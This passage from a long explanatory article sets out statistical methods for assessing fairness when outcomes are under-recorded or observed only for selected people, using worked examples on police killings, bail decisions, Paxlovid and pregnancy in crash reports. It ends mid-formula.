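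Suppose that in group A the charity has helped 300 people, and 150 of them are among the hospital's 400 recorded cases. The hospital has therefore recorded half of the charity's clients. If it has also recorded half of the other cases, there are 800 cases in total. Statisticians call this calculation capture-recapture, after the method biologists use to estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a later catch.

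Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, derive the general formula. Two lists are independent if being on one makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other. The share of cases on both lists then equals the share on one multiplied by the share on the other, which rearranges to

total cases = list 1 × list 2 ÷ overlap

Suppose the charity has helped 480 people in group B, 120 of whom are on the hospital's list. The total is 400 × 480 ÷ 120 = 1,600. The assessor has found the true number of cases in both groups without a survey. Merging the lists would have given 550 people in A and 760 in B, a B-to-A ratio of 1.4 instead of 2.

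Each group has three counts (hospital only, charity only and both), which are enough to find the total number of cases and the share on each list. *A Test for Differential Ascertainment in Case-Control Studies* (2019) applies a model of this kind to child maltreatment and likewise counts six observations and six unknowns for two groups.

### When the lists are not independent

Lum and Ball warn that the independence assumption rarely holds. The table shows how several faults would change the estimates when the true totals are 800 and 1,600.

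| Fault | Estimate in A | Estimate in B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 1,600 | 2.0 |
| Severe cases in A are likelier to be on both lists | 615 | 1,600 | 2.6 |
| Half of B's cases avoid both organisations | 800 | 800 | 1.0 |
| The overlap is a third too large in both groups | 600 | 1,200 | 2.0 |
| Clerks fail to match a tenth of the shared names in B | 800 | 1,778 | 2.2 |

Suppose that 400 of A's 800 cases are severe and 400 are mild. The hospital has recorded 300 severe and 100 mild cases, and the charity has helped 240 severe and 60 mild ones. If the lists are independent within each group, they share 180 severe and 15 mild cases, so the formula still gives only 400 × 300 ÷ 195, or about 615 cases. An assessor who knew the severity of each case could apply the formula to each group separately and get 400 for each.

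People who avoid both organisations are harder to account for because they appear on no list. Lum and Ball give the example of communities that distrust the government and avoid both the police and social workers. In the table, such avoidance makes a real disparity disappear.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If two organisations cover different districts, for example, few cases will be on both lists. If dependence enlarges the overlap by the same factor in both groups, it cancels out of the ratio, but an assessor has no particular reason to expect this.

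Three lists produce seven counts, which are enough to estimate the dependence between each pair of lists if there is no further dependence among all three. With only two lists, information about the strength of the dependence has to come from outside the lists.

### Deaths at the hands of the police

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used two official lists to estimate that police killed 7,427 people in eight years between 2003 and 2011. The estimate assumed that the lists were independent, which is doubtful. For one list, 26 states found cases only through the news media, and a killing that attracts reporters is probably also more likely to reach the other list. Lum and Ball used data from other countries to estimate how dependent such lists are.

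To allow for dependence, Lum and Ball used the equation

unlisted cases = odds ratio × (list 1 only × list 2 only ÷ both)

The odds ratio is the odds of being on one list for cases that are on the other, divided by the same odds for cases that are not. If the lists are independent, the ratio is 1 and the estimated number of unlisted killings is 1,939 × 1,704 ÷ 1,681, or about 1,966. Lum and Ball estimated odds ratios from lists of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria. In each country, between 68 and 93 per cent of the pairs of lists were positively dependent. Using these ratios raised the estimated American total to about 10,000, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4.

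A later study, *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017), used a much more complete list. It compared death certificates for 2015 with The Counted, a database that the Guardian newspaper compiled from news reports. 599 deaths were only in The Counted, 36 were only in the official death statistics and 487 were in both. If the two lists were independent, 44 deaths were on neither and the total was 1,166. The official statistics included 44.9 per cent of that total.

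Lum and Ball's total comes to 1,250 killings a year. That exceeds the estimate for the whole country in 2015, even though it leaves out the roughly 30 per cent of jurisdictions that sent no data. This casts some doubt on the dependence that Lum and Ball borrowed, but the comparison is rough because the years and definitions differ.

Feldman and colleagues also calculated a "maximum plausible" total of 1,233, using a dependence of 0.93 that they attribute to Lum and Ball. In Lum and Ball's table, 0.93 is the share of list pairs in Kosovo that were positively dependent, not the strength of the dependence. It enters the model as the logarithm of an odds ratio, which makes the odds ratio 2.5, close to Lum and Ball's typical value rather than a maximum. An odds ratio of 5 would raise the total only to about 1,340, because The Counted contains so many of the deaths that few are left to estimate.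 But both sources rely partly on what police departments disclose, so a death that police conceal could be missing from both.

The recording rate by race is the important result for a fairness assessment. Among deaths in The Counted that Feldman and colleagues could match to a death certificate, the official statistics had misclassified 61.1 per cent of black people's deaths and 51.6 per cent of white people's. After they adjusted for county income, the use of a firearm and other factors, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that there was no evidence that underreporting varied by race.

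That conclusion is about causes, but an assessor who wants to correct each group's count needs the unadjusted rates, because a death is missing whether race or county income explains the omission. If the unadjusted rates are right, the official statistics include 39 per cent of black deaths and 48 per cent of white deaths, so they understate the ratio of black to white deaths by about a fifth. The distortion seems smaller over a longer period. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* estimates that official statistics missed 59.5 per cent of deaths among black people and about 56 per cent among white people between 1980 and 2018.

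Matching names is another possible source of bias. Feldman and colleagues found a death certificate for 93.3 per cent of white people in The Counted but only 87.7 per cent of Hispanic people. They assumed that the official statistics had classified unmatched deaths correctly as often as matched ones. If they had treated every unmatched death as missing from the official statistics, they would have made the recording of Hispanic deaths look worse than it was.

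### Two imperfect tests in two populations

Capture-recapture assumes that everyone on either list is a true case. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) also allows for false positives. It considers two medical tests with unknown error rates that doctors give to everyone in two populations.

In each population, a person can be positive on both tests, on one, on the other or on neither. The four shares add up to 100 per cent, so three are free to vary, which makes six free cells across the two populations. There are also six unknowns: the prevalence in each population, the share of cases that each test detects (s₁ and s₂) and the share of non-cases that each wrongly marks as positive (f₁ and f₂). Each cell gives an equation. For people who are positive on both tests, it is

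share positive on both = π × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions under which the equations can be solved:

- The prevalence differs between the populations.
- Each test is equally accurate in both populations.
- The tests are independent given the truth, so among cases, or among non-cases, the result of one test says nothing about the result of the other.

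If both populations had the same prevalence, the second would only repeat the equations of the first. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock, ran into this problem. The researchers had planned to compare live animals with animals in abattoirs, but the two groups had similar infection rates, so they combined the groups and used prior information about the accuracy of one test instead.

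There are always two solutions, because swapping cases with non-cases and reversing the error rates produces the same data. The assessor must therefore assume that at least one test is better than guessing.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the prevalence was 2.7 per cent in the school district and 71.7 per cent in the sanatorium, and that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, although the confirmed patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data. The choice of tests was also odd, because Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both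 of their tests looked for a reaction in the skin of the arm.

### Why the two populations should not be the two groups

Hui and Walter suggest that the populations could be males and females. This would be a mistake in a fairness assessment, because it assumes that the tests are equally accurate for both sexes, which is what the assessor doubts. In the running example, the hospital's records mark 4 per cent of A and 4 per cent of B as cases. A test that was better than guessing and equally accurate in both groups could produce equal percentages only if the condition were equally common in both.

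The data may not show that the tests' accuracy differs between groups. Suppose that 10 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another have a disease. In the first group, each of two tests detects 80 per cent of cases and wrongly marks 10 per cent of non-cases as cases. In the second, each detects 70 per cent of cases and wrongly marks 5 per cent of non-cases. Hui and Walter's equations, which assume that each test is equally accurate in both groups, would put prevalence at about 10 and 31 per cent. This wrong answer would fit the data perfectly. With six equations and six unknowns, no data are left to test the assumptions.

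A better design splits each group into two subpopulations with different prevalence, such as the residents of two districts. That gives twelve free cells for twelve unknowns and allows the tests to be more accurate in one group than in the other. Within a group, each test must be equally accurate in both subpopulations, so splitting by age would be risky if the disease is harder to detect in young people.

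With three tests, subpopulations are unnecessary. Each group then has eight possible combinations of results, which give seven free proportions for seven unknowns (one prevalence and six error rates). However, all three tests must be independent given the true outcome.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies Hui and Walter's method to classifiers instead of medical tests. An assessor could treat the screening tool itself as one test and the hospital's records as the other, and the equations would then give the tool's recall and false positive rate directly. But a tool trained on those records probably misses the same kinds of people as the hospital does. The equations would count these shared mistakes as agreement about the truth, which would make both the tool and the records look more accurate than they are.

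Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, face the same difficulty with labels from large language models, which researchers use to decide, for instance, whether a post accuses an official of corruption. Some texts are hard for every model, so the models tend to make mistakes on the same texts. Egami and Shin use three or more models and require their errors to be independent only among texts with the same true label and the same observed features, such as length or difficulty. This is like separating severe from mild cases in capture-recapture, and it works only if the features account for whatever makes the models err together. Adding a fourth model makes it possible to test the assumption statistically. Egami and Shin also recommend choosing models from different families, which should share fewer mistakes.

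### Can one proxy reveal bias in another?

Often the available measures are proxies for something broader rather than repeated tests for one condition. Health spending and the number of chronic illnesses, for example, are both proxies for a patient's health. Mhasawade and colleagues work out when a fairness result for a proxy also holds for the true outcome. They consider a risk score fair if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group.

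What counts as an unbiased proxy depends on whether the true outcome causes the proxy or the proxy causes the outcome. Spending is a downstream proxy for health because poor health causes spending. High blood pressure is an upstream proxy for later strokes because it can cause them. A downstream proxy is unbiased if people with the same true outcome have the same chance of each proxy value in both groups. An upstream proxy is unbiased if people with the same proxy value have the same chance of the true outcome in both groups. Hospital records that contain half of group A's cases and a quarter of group B's are therefore a biased downstream proxy.

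| Proxy | What always holds | What needs further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream, unbiased | If the score is unfair on the proxy, it is unfair on the true outcome | If it is fair on the proxy, it is fair on the true outcome |
| Upstream, unbiased | If the score is fair on the proxy, it is fair on the true outcome | If it is unfair on the proxy, it is unfair on the true outcome |
| Biased, either kind | Nothing | If it is fair on the proxy, it is unfair on the true outcome |

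A downstream proxy can fail to reveal unfairness if it is noisy. If a laboratory test gave nearly random results, the two groups would look alike on it however much their health differed. In simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues, a model trained on a biased proxy looked fair on that proxy but unfair on the true outcome and on two unbiased proxies. The gap was smaller on the noisier of the two unbiased proxies.

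An unbiased proxy, whether upstream or downstream, could therefore reveal bias in the other. This did not work when both proxies were biased, because even a fair model trained on the true outcome looked unfair when evaluated against either proxy.

Mhasawade and colleagues then returned to the programme that selected patients by predicted spending, using a synthetic version of its data. Adding race to the model made spending equal for black and white patients with the same score near the cut-off, so someone checking only spending would have thought the model had improved. But black patients already had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, and adding race widened that gap.

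This reading is correct only if the number of chronic illnesses is an unbiased measure of health, as Mhasawade and colleagues assume. If doctors leave more of black patients' illnesses undiagnosed, the true gap is even wider. If two proxies disagree, at least one is biased, but the disagreement alone does not show which. Mhasawade and colleagues say they do not know how to detect a biased proxy when no unbiased one is available.

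### Treating health as a hidden variable

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, use the same health data but do not rely on any single proxy. They treat true health as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes but that affects everything doctors and insurers measure. Their model has eight indicators, including blood pressure, cholesterol, the severity of diabetes, the number of chronic illnesses and the cost of care. In simplified form, the equation for each indicator is

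indicator = constant + b × health + δ × group + error

b is how strongly the indicator is linked to health, and δ is the difference between groups among equally healthy people. The model assumes the errors are independent across indicators, so the indicators are correlated only because they all reflect health. It also assumes straight-line relationships and normally distributed errors.

Boeschoten and colleagues first corrected a score that predicted cost to treat patients alike regardless of race. Black patients still had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. When the score predicted latent health instead, the gap was much smaller. We would expect some improvement, since the number of chronic illnesses helps define latent health.

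They also estimated δ for each indicator. For cost it was 0.198 on a logarithmic scale, which they interpret as 21.9 per cent higher costs for white patients than for equally healthy black patients. On this interpretation, a white patient with costs of $10,000 would be as healthy as a black patient with costs of about $8,200. However, the note to their table defines a positive δ as a higher value for black patients, which would reverse the result. The text's interpretation fits the earlier research on unequal access to care, but the paper does not resolve the contradiction.

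The number of chronic illnesses also had a large δ, which casts doubt on Mhasawade and colleagues' use of it as an unbiased proxy. But Boeschoten and colleagues let only one indicator at a time differ between equally healthy patients, so each estimate depends on the other seven being unbiased on the whole. If poor access to care made every indicator look better for black patients, the model would overestimate their health. Laboratory results are useful because they don't depend on how much an insurer paid, although a patient still has to see a doctor to have a blood test.

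### A single source with no second list

Where police and hospital lists both exist, researchers can compare recording rates between groups directly. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites a study from Hong Kong in which police had recorded nearly 60 per cent of crashes that required hospital care, but only about a third of those involving children or cyclists.

Rafe and Das had only one source. They wanted to know how many pregnant women are involved in car crashes in Texas, where crash reports have no field for pregnancy. Police officers sometimes mention pregnancy in their written descriptions, so the researchers searched all 5,018,079 descriptions from 2017 to 2025 for keywords and found 6,840 matches. An AI model called Jev, which estimates probabilities for the answers to fixed questions about a text, classified 5,333 of them as describing a pregnant person in the crash.

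To find cases the keywords had missed, Rafe and Das ran the model on a random sample of 499,306 unflagged descriptions. It marked 45 as mentioning a pregnancy. People checked 42 candidates and confirmed 14, which implies about 148 missed cases across the state. With a small correction for the model's errors, the total came to 5,467 crashes.

This audit could find only pregnancies that an officer had written down, so Rafe and Das used birth rates to estimate the total. They estimated that between 4.6 and 5.0 per cent of Texan women aged 15 to 44 are pregnant at any time, and applied this share, adjusted for age, to the women who were driving in crashes. For 2019 this gives about 15,900 pregnant drivers, of whom the police descriptions identify about 490, or 3.1 per cent, as pregnant. The audit had raised the count by less than 3 per cent, although this estimate suggests that about 97 per cent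 of pregnant drivers are not recorded as pregnant.

The expected number is uncertain. It leaves out pregnancies that do not end in a live birth, which makes recording look more complete than it is. It also assumes that pregnant women are as likely to crash as other women of the same age, but Rafe and Das could not establish whether their true risk is higher or lower.

Recording also seems to vary between places and between drivers. Among the ten largest counties, the rate of documented pregnancy per 1,000 female drivers was about eight times as high in Bexar County as in Hidalgo County, a difference that Rafe and Das suspect reflects police habits. Drivers whom police recorded as injured had nearly 22 times the odds of a documented pregnancy, after adjustment for other features of the crash, probably because officers ask about pregnancy mainly when a woman is hurt.

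In the records, pregnancy is also associated with serious or fatal crashes (odds ratio 1.62). Rafe and Das recalculated this ratio under 81 combinations of assumed recording rates for serious and less serious crashes, and got values from 0.03 to 88. They therefore draw no conclusion about whether pregnant drivers have more serious crashes.

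## What can be learned when outcomes are seen only for people whom someone selected?

A defendant who stays in jail until trial cannot miss a hearing, so a second list cannot supply the outcomes that are missing under selective labels.

Assessors usually test a system on the people whose outcomes they have. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that such a test measures error only among people selected by an earlier decision.

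### Why released defendants are a poor guide to all defendants

Suppose 100 defendants in one group have identical files, and a risk tool recommends releasing all of them. The judge also notices who has brought family. The 50 defendants with relatives present have a 20 per cent risk of missing their next hearing if released, and the judge releases them. The other 50 have a 60 per cent risk, and the judge detains them. The court's records show that the tool's advice was wrong for 20 per cent of the released defendants, although it was wrong for 40 per cent of all 100.

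A second group has the same files and the same mixture of risks, but its hearings take place by video, so the judge can't see any relatives and in effect releases half the defendants at random. The records show an error rate of 40 per cent, which is the true rate for the whole group. An assessor who compared released defendants would conclude that the tool is wrong twice as often for the second group, although it is equally accurate for both.

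The family's presence is what statisticians call an unobserved confounder, because it affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's conduct but is not in the file. It distorts the tool as well as the assessment, since a model trained on the released defendants in the first group would predict a 20 per cent risk for everyone with that file.

Some comparisons fail even without a confounder. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves, for three common fairness measures, that equality among accepted people does not guarantee equality in the whole population. In lending, one of these measures compares how likely people who would repay are to get a loan in each group. A lender that calculates this from its borrowers alone will find a rate of 100 per cent in both groups, because everyone in the data got a loan.

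The lender could instead fill the gaps with predictions. For the share of each group who would repay, the resulting error is simple:

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and ε is the amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among refused applicants. The same ε in both groups can still distort the comparison if the lender refuses them at different rates. For example, if the lender refuses 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, and ε is 10 percentage points in both, the measured gap is off by 5 − 2 = 3 points.

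The paper proposes estimating ε from people accepted earlier, giving more weight to those who resemble refused applicants. The method works if an algorithm makes the decisions from recorded features alone. It would fail for the judge who noticed the relatives.

### Reducing the problem to four numbers

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found a way to account for what judges see that isn't in the case file. They asked whether an algorithm that recommends release in New York City would treat white and black defendants alike if their conduct after release would be the same. They counted failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime before trial as misconduct.

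Their measure starts with defendants who would commit misconduct if released. Among them, it takes the share of white defendants whom the algorithm recommends releasing, minus the share of black defendants. It then does the same among defendants who would not commit misconduct, and averages the two gaps:

disparity = gap among those who would behave × (1 − m) + gap among those who would misbehave × m

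where m is the share of all defendants who would misbehave. A positive result means that the algorithm is more lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same conduct.

For each race, let μ be the share who would misbehave, t the share whom the algorithm recommends releasing, and ρ the share who belong to both groups. Then

share recommended for release among those who would misbehave = ρ ÷ μ

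share recommended for release among those who would behave = (t − ρ) ÷ (1 − μ)

The assessor can count t because the algorithm makes a recommendation for every defendant, including those detained. Four numbers remain unknown: μ and ρ for each race. The assessor does not have to work out what any particular detained defendant would have done.

In this notation, μ is the prevalence of misconduct. It could come from an outside estimate, for instance in a Bayesian model that treats prevalence as known. But no survey would supply ρ, which depends on the algorithm.

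### Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone

If one judge received a random sample of cases and released every defendant, researchers could calculate all four numbers from that judge's records. No such judge exists, but judges differ in how lenient they are, and New York rotates them through court shifts in a way that police, lawyers and defendants can hardly predict. Judges who work in the same court in the same period therefore see similar defendants, and the defendants they release differ mainly because of the judges' decisions.

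Suppose that the misconduct rate among released white defendants is 30 per cent for judges who release 70 per cent of white defendants, 32 per cent for judges who release 80 per cent, and 34 per cent for judges who release 90 per cent. The rate rises because more lenient judges release riskier people. Extending a line through these points to a release rate of 100 per cent gives an estimate of 36 per cent for μ among white defendants. To estimate ρ, the assessor does the same with the share of each judge's released defendants who committed misconduct and whom the algorithm would also have released.

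Arnold and colleagues used 595,186 cases that came before 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. The judges released 73 per cent of defendants. The researchers trained the algorithm on the released defendants' charges and criminal histories, but not their race or sex, and set its cut-off so that it would also release 73 per cent.

| Estimated share | White defendants | Black defendants |
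|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and the algorithm recommends release (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Recommended for release, among those who would commit misconduct (ρ ÷ μ) | 65% | 49% |
| Recommended for release, among those who would not | About 85% | About 83% |

The last two rows follow from the published estimates. The final row also requires t for each race, which one can approximate from the average release rate and the gap between the races. Arnold and colleagues estimate the overall disparity at 7.9 percentage points, about three-quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points between the shares of white and black defendants recommended for release. A simpler model, similar to a risk tool that many courts use, had a disparity of 6.7 points.

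About four-fifths of the disparity comes from defendants who would misbehave, and only the gap in that group is statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithm is more likely to recommend releasing these defendants by mistake if they are white. Among defendants who would have behaved, it recommends detaining only a slightly larger share of black defendants than white ones, so an assessor concerned only with needless detention would find little wrong with it.

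### Did the missing outcomes matter in New York?

Arnold and colleagues also calculated the disparity among released defendants alone. It was 1.2 points lower than the corrected figure, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They conclude that the potential for selection bias was limited in this setting.

That is reasonable for New York, where judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants. A bank that approves one applicant in five lacks outcomes for a much larger share of people. The researchers also had to make the correction to learn that it was small. In the working-paper version of the study, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) note that the two measures agree only under strong conditions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

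### How far can the line be trusted?

The four numbers depend on a part of the graph that contains no judges. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, examine this problem for the judges' own decisions, using the same cases and measure of disparity, and try three ways of fitting the line.

| Line through the judges | White defendants who would misbehave | Black defendants who would misbehave | Disparity in judges' decisions |
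|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear, which gives most weight to nearby judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The local linear version, which supplied the estimates for the algorithm, gives the smallest disparity for the judges, who released white defendants 6.8 points more often than black defendants in the same court and period. Even to remove that smallest disparity, the judges would have had to release about 2,600 more black defendants a year. The algorithm's estimated disparity is 7.9 points at the same overall release rate, so replacing the judges with it would probably have widened the gap.

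An assessor who distrusts all three lines can still set limits on μ. Among white defendants, 20.4 per cent were released and committed misconduct, while judges detained 23.3 per cent. If none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct after release, μ is 20.4 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 43.7 per cent. The same reasoning gives a range of 23.1 to 53.6 per cent for black defendants.

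If white defendants' risk of misconduct on release is 34.6 per cent, black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6 per cent for the disparity in judges' decisions to disappear. That would mean about 93 per cent of detained black defendants would have committed misconduct if released, against 61 per cent of detained white defendants. The local linear estimates imply 67 per cent for detained black defendants and the same 61 per cent for detained white defendants. The 93 per cent figure is consistent with the data but hard to believe.

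Lenient judges narrow these limits because they leave fewer outcomes unknown. Using only what is known at a release rate of 80 per cent, Arnold and colleagues put the disparity in judges' decisions between 2 and 9 points, and at 90 per cent they put it between 4 and 7. But in hiring, the most generous manager might take on only 10 per cent of applicants. The possible range for the share of all applicants who could do the job would then be 90 points wide, and any single estimate would depend almost entirely on the line chosen for extrapolation.

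The researchers also tested the lines on a prediction of misconduct from each defendant's file, which they could calculate for everyone. Lines fitted to released defendants came close to the true average prediction for all defendants, although the local linear one narrowly missed it for white defendants. This is reassuring about the shape of the lines, but the prediction includes nothing that a judge saw only in court, so the test leaves out the most difficult part of the selection.

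The method has three main requirements:

- **Random assignment:** each judge must receive comparable defendants. In New York, a judge's leniency had no statistically significant relationship with the defendants' recorded characteristics, although the result was closer to significance for black defendants (p = 0.10) than for white ones (p = 0.30).
- **Some very lenient decision-makers:** the line must not have far to go. Some of the New York judges released 85 per cent of defendants or more.
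- **No other influence on the outcome:** a judge may affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining. If a large cash bail made released defendants behave better, judges' release rates would not fully explain the differences in misconduct. Earlier studies found no such effect of the bail amount.

Arnold and colleagues suggest applying the method to police officers, employers, benefits examiners and doctors. Random assignment is plausible where cases go to whoever is on duty, but much less plausible where patients choose their doctors.

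### Misconduct still includes arrests

Even a perfect line would show only what the records would have contained if judges had released everyone. The records count new arrests rather than new crimes, so unequal policing can make black defendants look riskier than white defendants who behave the same way.

Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that over-policing could account for part of the difference in risk. They take this difference as given and measure only what the judge or algorithm adds to it. Comparing defendants by their actual offending would require bounds on the number of hidden offences.

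Failure to appear in court is a more reliable outcome than arrest, because the court can see who is absent. It is also the only risk that New York law directed judges to consider. An assessor who doubts the arrest data could therefore run the same analysis on missed hearings alone.

### Removing the disparity from an algorithm

In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use the same approach to correct a risk score. They consider linear scores, which add up a defendant's characteristics with a weight on each. For such a score,

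disparity = Σ Γₖβₖ

where βₖ is the weight on characteristic k, and Γₖ is the difference in that characteristic between black and white defendants who would behave in the same way. For example, suppose that 30 per cent of black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants with the same conduct have an earlier felony conviction. If the score adds 8 points for a conviction, this characteristic alone makes black defendants' scores 0.8 points higher on average.

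The correction subtracts Γₖ from each black defendant's entry before anyone fits the score. In the example, an entry of 1 for a conviction becomes 0.9, and an entry of 0 becomes −0.1. Black and white defendants with the same conduct then have the same average for every characteristic, so a linear score that uses the adjusted entries cannot have this kind of disparity. Γₖ depends on the unobserved conduct of detained defendants, so the researchers again estimate the necessary averages by extending lines across judges.

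According to the September 2024 draft, a conventional score based on 12 characteristics rated black defendants 2.5 percentage points riskier than white defendants with the same conduct. The corrected score removed this gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1 per cent lower.

The gains in accuracy and fairness, which the paper calls a rare "free lunch", came from different steps. Allowing for the missing outcomes reduced the error by about 12.5 per cent and left the disparity almost unchanged. Adjusting the characteristics then removed the disparity and made the score very slightly less accurate. A version that adjusted the characteristics but was trained only on released defendants also had a small, statistically insignificant disparity. In this city, then, the missing outcomes harmed accuracy more than fairness. The accuracy figures rely on the extended lines, since nobody can observe what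 detained defendants would have done if released.

The correction may also violate American law because it uses race explicitly, even though it reduces the risk that a court will find the score's effects discriminatory.

### Using data from before a treatment existed

Without random assignment, an assessor may still have data from a time when nobody could be selected. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) use such data in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* to study scarce treatments. They ask what share of the patients who would die without a drug receive it, and whether this share differs between groups. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. But every patient went without the drug before it existed, so records from that time show the untreated risk of death, unaffected by doctors' choices about whom to treat.

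In their illustration, 90 of 100 patients would die untreated, and a doctor treats 50. At worst, the doctor treats all 10 patients who would have survived anyway, which leaves 40 treatments for the 90 in danger. At best, all 50 treatments go to patients in danger. The treatment rate among patients in danger is therefore between 44 and 56 per cent, regardless of what the doctor knew that isn't in the records.

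With lower risks, the limits can be useless. If 30 of 100 patients would die and a doctor treats 30, the drug may have reached everyone in danger or no one. Recorded features can narrow the limits. Suppose 30 of the patients are old and 70 are young. Of the old patients, 27 would die and the doctor treats 24. Of the young, 3 would die and the doctor treats 6. Then between 21 and 24 of the old patients in danger must have received the drug, and between 0 and 3 of the young. Overall, the drug reached between 70 and 90 per cent of the patients in danger.

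This works only if patients with the same recorded features have the same untreated risk before and after the drug arrives, and if the patients in danger within each group have the same mix of features in both periods. Byun and colleagues expect the risk to be stable when its biological causes are stable. That is more likely for a long-familiar disease than for one that is changing quickly.

### Who received Paxlovid?

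Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, a drug for Covid-19, using American records from 76 data centres. The full database covers about 18.4 million patients, 7.1 million of them with confirmed Covid-19, but the study focused on eligible outpatients. Because deaths were rare and more patients received the drug than would have died without it, the limits were useless even with the recorded features, as the researchers had expected.

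To narrow them, the researchers limited how strongly hidden factors could affect treatment. Their sensitivity parameter, γ, compares patients with the same recorded features:

1/γ ≤ (treatment rate among those who would survive untreated) ÷ (treatment rate among those who would die untreated) ≤ γ

A γ of 1 means that doctors knew nothing useful about the patient's risk beyond what was in the records. A γ of 1.11 allows the two treatment rates to differ by about 11 per cent in either direction.

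Suppose that patients of a certain type have a 1 per cent risk of death, and that doctors treat 20 per cent of them in one group and 15 per cent in another. With γ at 1.11, the treatment rate among those in danger is between 18.0 and 22.2 per cent in the first group and between 13.5 and 16.6 per cent in the second. The ranges do not overlap, so the second group is worse served. With γ at 1.2, the ranges become 16.7 to 24.0 per cent and 12.5 to 18.0 per cent, which overlap, so that conclusion no longer follows.

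In the real data, black patients who would have died untreated were less likely to receive Paxlovid than comparable white patients for any γ up to 1.11, and less likely than comparable Asian patients for any γ up to 1.21. To judge whether these values are large, Byun and colleagues removed diabetes from the recorded features and measured how much it affected treatment, which gave a γ of 1.09. To explain the disparities, a hidden factor would therefore need to influence treatment more than diabetes does.

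The comparison with Asian patients has a reasonable margin, but 1.11 is only just above 1.09. Several hidden factors together could easily exceed it, such as how ill patients looked and how soon they sought help. The assumption of stable risk is also less plausible for Covid-19, because new variants and vaccination changed how dangerous an infection was. And the study includes only people with a positive test on record. If one group had less access to testing, its untested patients, who had little chance of getting the drug, are missing from the comparison.

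### Is there a fairer algorithm that is no less accurate?

A regulator may want to know whether a company could replace its algorithm with a better one, rather than how large the disparity is. American employment law can make a hiring practice unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study what one can conclude about such alternatives when some outcomes are missing. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied New York's street trees.)

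One way to judge an algorithm is by three numbers: its error in each of two groups and the difference in how it treats them. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm can improve one of these numbers without worsening another. Missing outcomes make both the algorithm's position and the frontier hard to locate.

Their main result needs no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means approving the same share of each group. The regulator takes the case most favorable to the existing algorithm, in which it was right about everyone whose outcome is unknown. If an alternative still makes fewer mistakes in both groups and has no larger gap in approval rates, then it is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

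Suppose each of two groups has 100 loan applicants with the same file, and the algorithm would refuse them all. In each group, loan officers lent to 80 applicants, and 64 repaid. The regulator assumes that the other 20 would have defaulted, as the algorithm predicted. Refusing everyone in a group is then wrong 64 times and approving everyone is wrong 36 times, so approval is more accurate even under the assumption most favorable to the algorithm. If the officers had lent to 60 applicants in each group and 48 had repaid, refusal would be wrong 48 times and approval 52 times under the same assumption. The regulator could not rule out that the existing algorithm is as good as any.

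The method requires some known good outcomes and some known bad ones for every type of person, so it cannot handle applicants whom every officer refuses. Fairness is also easy to measure here, because counting approvals requires no outcomes. The result helps a regulator find a more accurate algorithm without increasing the gap in approvals, but it does not show whether people who would repay have an equal chance of getting a loan.

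For other measures of accuracy and fairness, Liu and colleagues assume that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded features. An assessor can then locate the whole frontier by giving more weight to borrowers who had a low chance of approval, as with cases that were unlikely to be recorded. The assumption holds if a computer approved people by lottery, with odds that depended only on their files. It may fail if loan officers also used unrecorded information from interviews.

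## What is gained by adding one known prevalence or a small sample of true outcomes?

An assessor who cannot find a survey figure for each group may still find one for the whole population. Such a figure made groups A and B look equal when used alone, but it is much more useful when combined with an estimate of how the groups differ.

In the running example, PURPLE used the symptoms in the records to estimate that the condition is twice as common in B as in A. Suppose an outside source puts prevalence at 12 per cent across both groups. The overall prevalence is the average of the groups' prevalences, weighted by group size, so

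prevalence in A = overall prevalence ÷ (A's share of people + ratio × B's share of people)

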